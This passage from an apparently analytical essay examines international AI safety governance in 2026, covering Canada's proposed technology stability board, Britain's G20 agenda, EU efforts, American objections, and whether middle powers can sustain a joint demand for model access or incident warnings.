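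Governments in the network do not have to act on its results, and developers do not have to give it models. A joint test of a new American model would need the same cooperation from the company and the US government that AISI needs. A more realistic version of the committee's idea might be for the American institute to test the model at home and send Australia the findings. But Australia would then depend on an institute that has a small budget and has stopped publishing its research.

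### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a "technology stability" board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

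These two descriptions imply different powers. The Financial Stability Board can only recommend rules, and national authorities decide whether to impose them on banks. An AI board could work the same way, but it would also need access to developers' models to test them before release. Only the United States could compel most of the leading developers to provide that access. Without American participation, the board would depend on developers' voluntary cooperation or on its members' control of their own markets.

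A body with no power over developers can still get information from them. In May, Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, whose members were worried about what Mythos could do to banks' security.

On 22 September Canada and 19 other countries called on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for AI. They wanted it to set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models reached certain levels of capability. The signatories included Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The statement did not commit them to join such an institution or accept its decisions.

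The board itself has less definite support. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe would work with Canada and others on model evaluation and early warnings. Uuk reports that in November the three organisations that urged European leaders to enforce the AI Act also asked them to back Canada's proposal. On 3 December, days after Canada disclosed a cyberattack on its government systems, Solomon said that a board had become "more urgent" but did not say whether it would definitely be created, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). No developer has agreed to submit its models to the board.

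### Britain's G20 presidency and the EU after the midterms

Britain hopes to use the G20, the group of leading economies. Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he also promised to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency.

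The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover the home governments of nearly all frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump can block any agreement. Britain also depends on his administration for AISI's access to models, so it may hesitate to press the United States in the G20.

The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after voters' concerns about AI and data centres helped Democrats win both chambers of Congress in November, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk cites. Von der Leyen said working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global rules, though it would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

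The election may do more for American legislation than for a global agreement. Congress can regulate developers at home, but the president conducts negotiations with other countries and can veto bills. Voters who object to a data centre in their town also don't necessarily want the UN to set standards for AI. By early December, neither the British nor the European effort had produced a text that bound any government or developer.

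### The American objection

Trump has dismissed worldwide AI rules as a "globalist scheme," but the concern behind this is more reasonable than the phrase suggests. Such rules would give countries without frontier developers a say over American companies, and those countries would lose little if new models came out more slowly. American companies might also follow the rules while competitors elsewhere secretly ignored them.

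Virkkunen replies that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are often international and likely to happen again. Narayan also warned in his October speech that the risks cross borders, citing the Medicare breach, according to ANI's *Build machines that serve us*. The breach shows why other governments have a legitimate interest in what happens inside American companies, since Australia could not protect itself from a test it knew nothing about. It is a strong argument for a duty to warn affected countries, but a weaker one for an international body that evaluates every model before release, because a breach during training can happen long before that evaluation.

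Washington is open to some international talks on AI safety. At a summit in May, the United States and China said they would resume their dialogue on the subject. China has powerful models of its own, so it can offer restraint in return, which most middle powers cannot do.

### Whether middle powers can hold a common position

Chatham House describes two choices for middle powers. A country can align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or special treatment in return for access to the best models. Or it can coordinate with other middle powers, sharing information about threats and negotiating with AI companies as a bloc. Chatham House prefers coordination because alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis. It also thinks the companies share some of these countries' interests, since the companies need their customers' trust and would suffer from widespread disruption.

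Brookings finds that countries still tend to align with Washington. Japan and South Korea were early members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. The EU joined in late June 2026, after initial French opposition. Earlier that month, an American order had cut Europeans off from two of Anthropic's models.

Joining Pax Silica may make it harder for a country to join other groups. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the letter was sent. Its immediate target was a new organisation led by China, but Brookings notes that the wording could also cover groups unconnected to China. Brookings also expects the United States to respond to an independent coalition by placing conditions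 on chip exports and cloud contracts, or by applying pressure through security alliances.

A coalition can fail even if all its members want it to succeed. Suppose five countries demand early access to new models for all of them, and the demand works only if nobody drops out. Success is worth 10 to each country. If one of them thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to hold firm, the chance that all four will is about 66%, so staying is worth about 6.6 and the country would leave for a private offer of access worth 7. If it were 95% sure of each partner, staying would be worth about 8.1 and it would refuse the offer. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how Washington could break up a coalition by making its members doubt one another.

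How tempted a country is to abandon a joint demand depends on what the countries are asking for. Early access is valuable partly because few have it. It gave Britain standing with other governments, and a developer worried about leaks has reason to keep the number of testers small. Warnings about incidents are easier to share, since Britain loses nothing if OpenAI also warns Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both said they would accept a duty to give such warnings. Countries would therefore find it easier to maintain a joint demand for warnings than one for early access.
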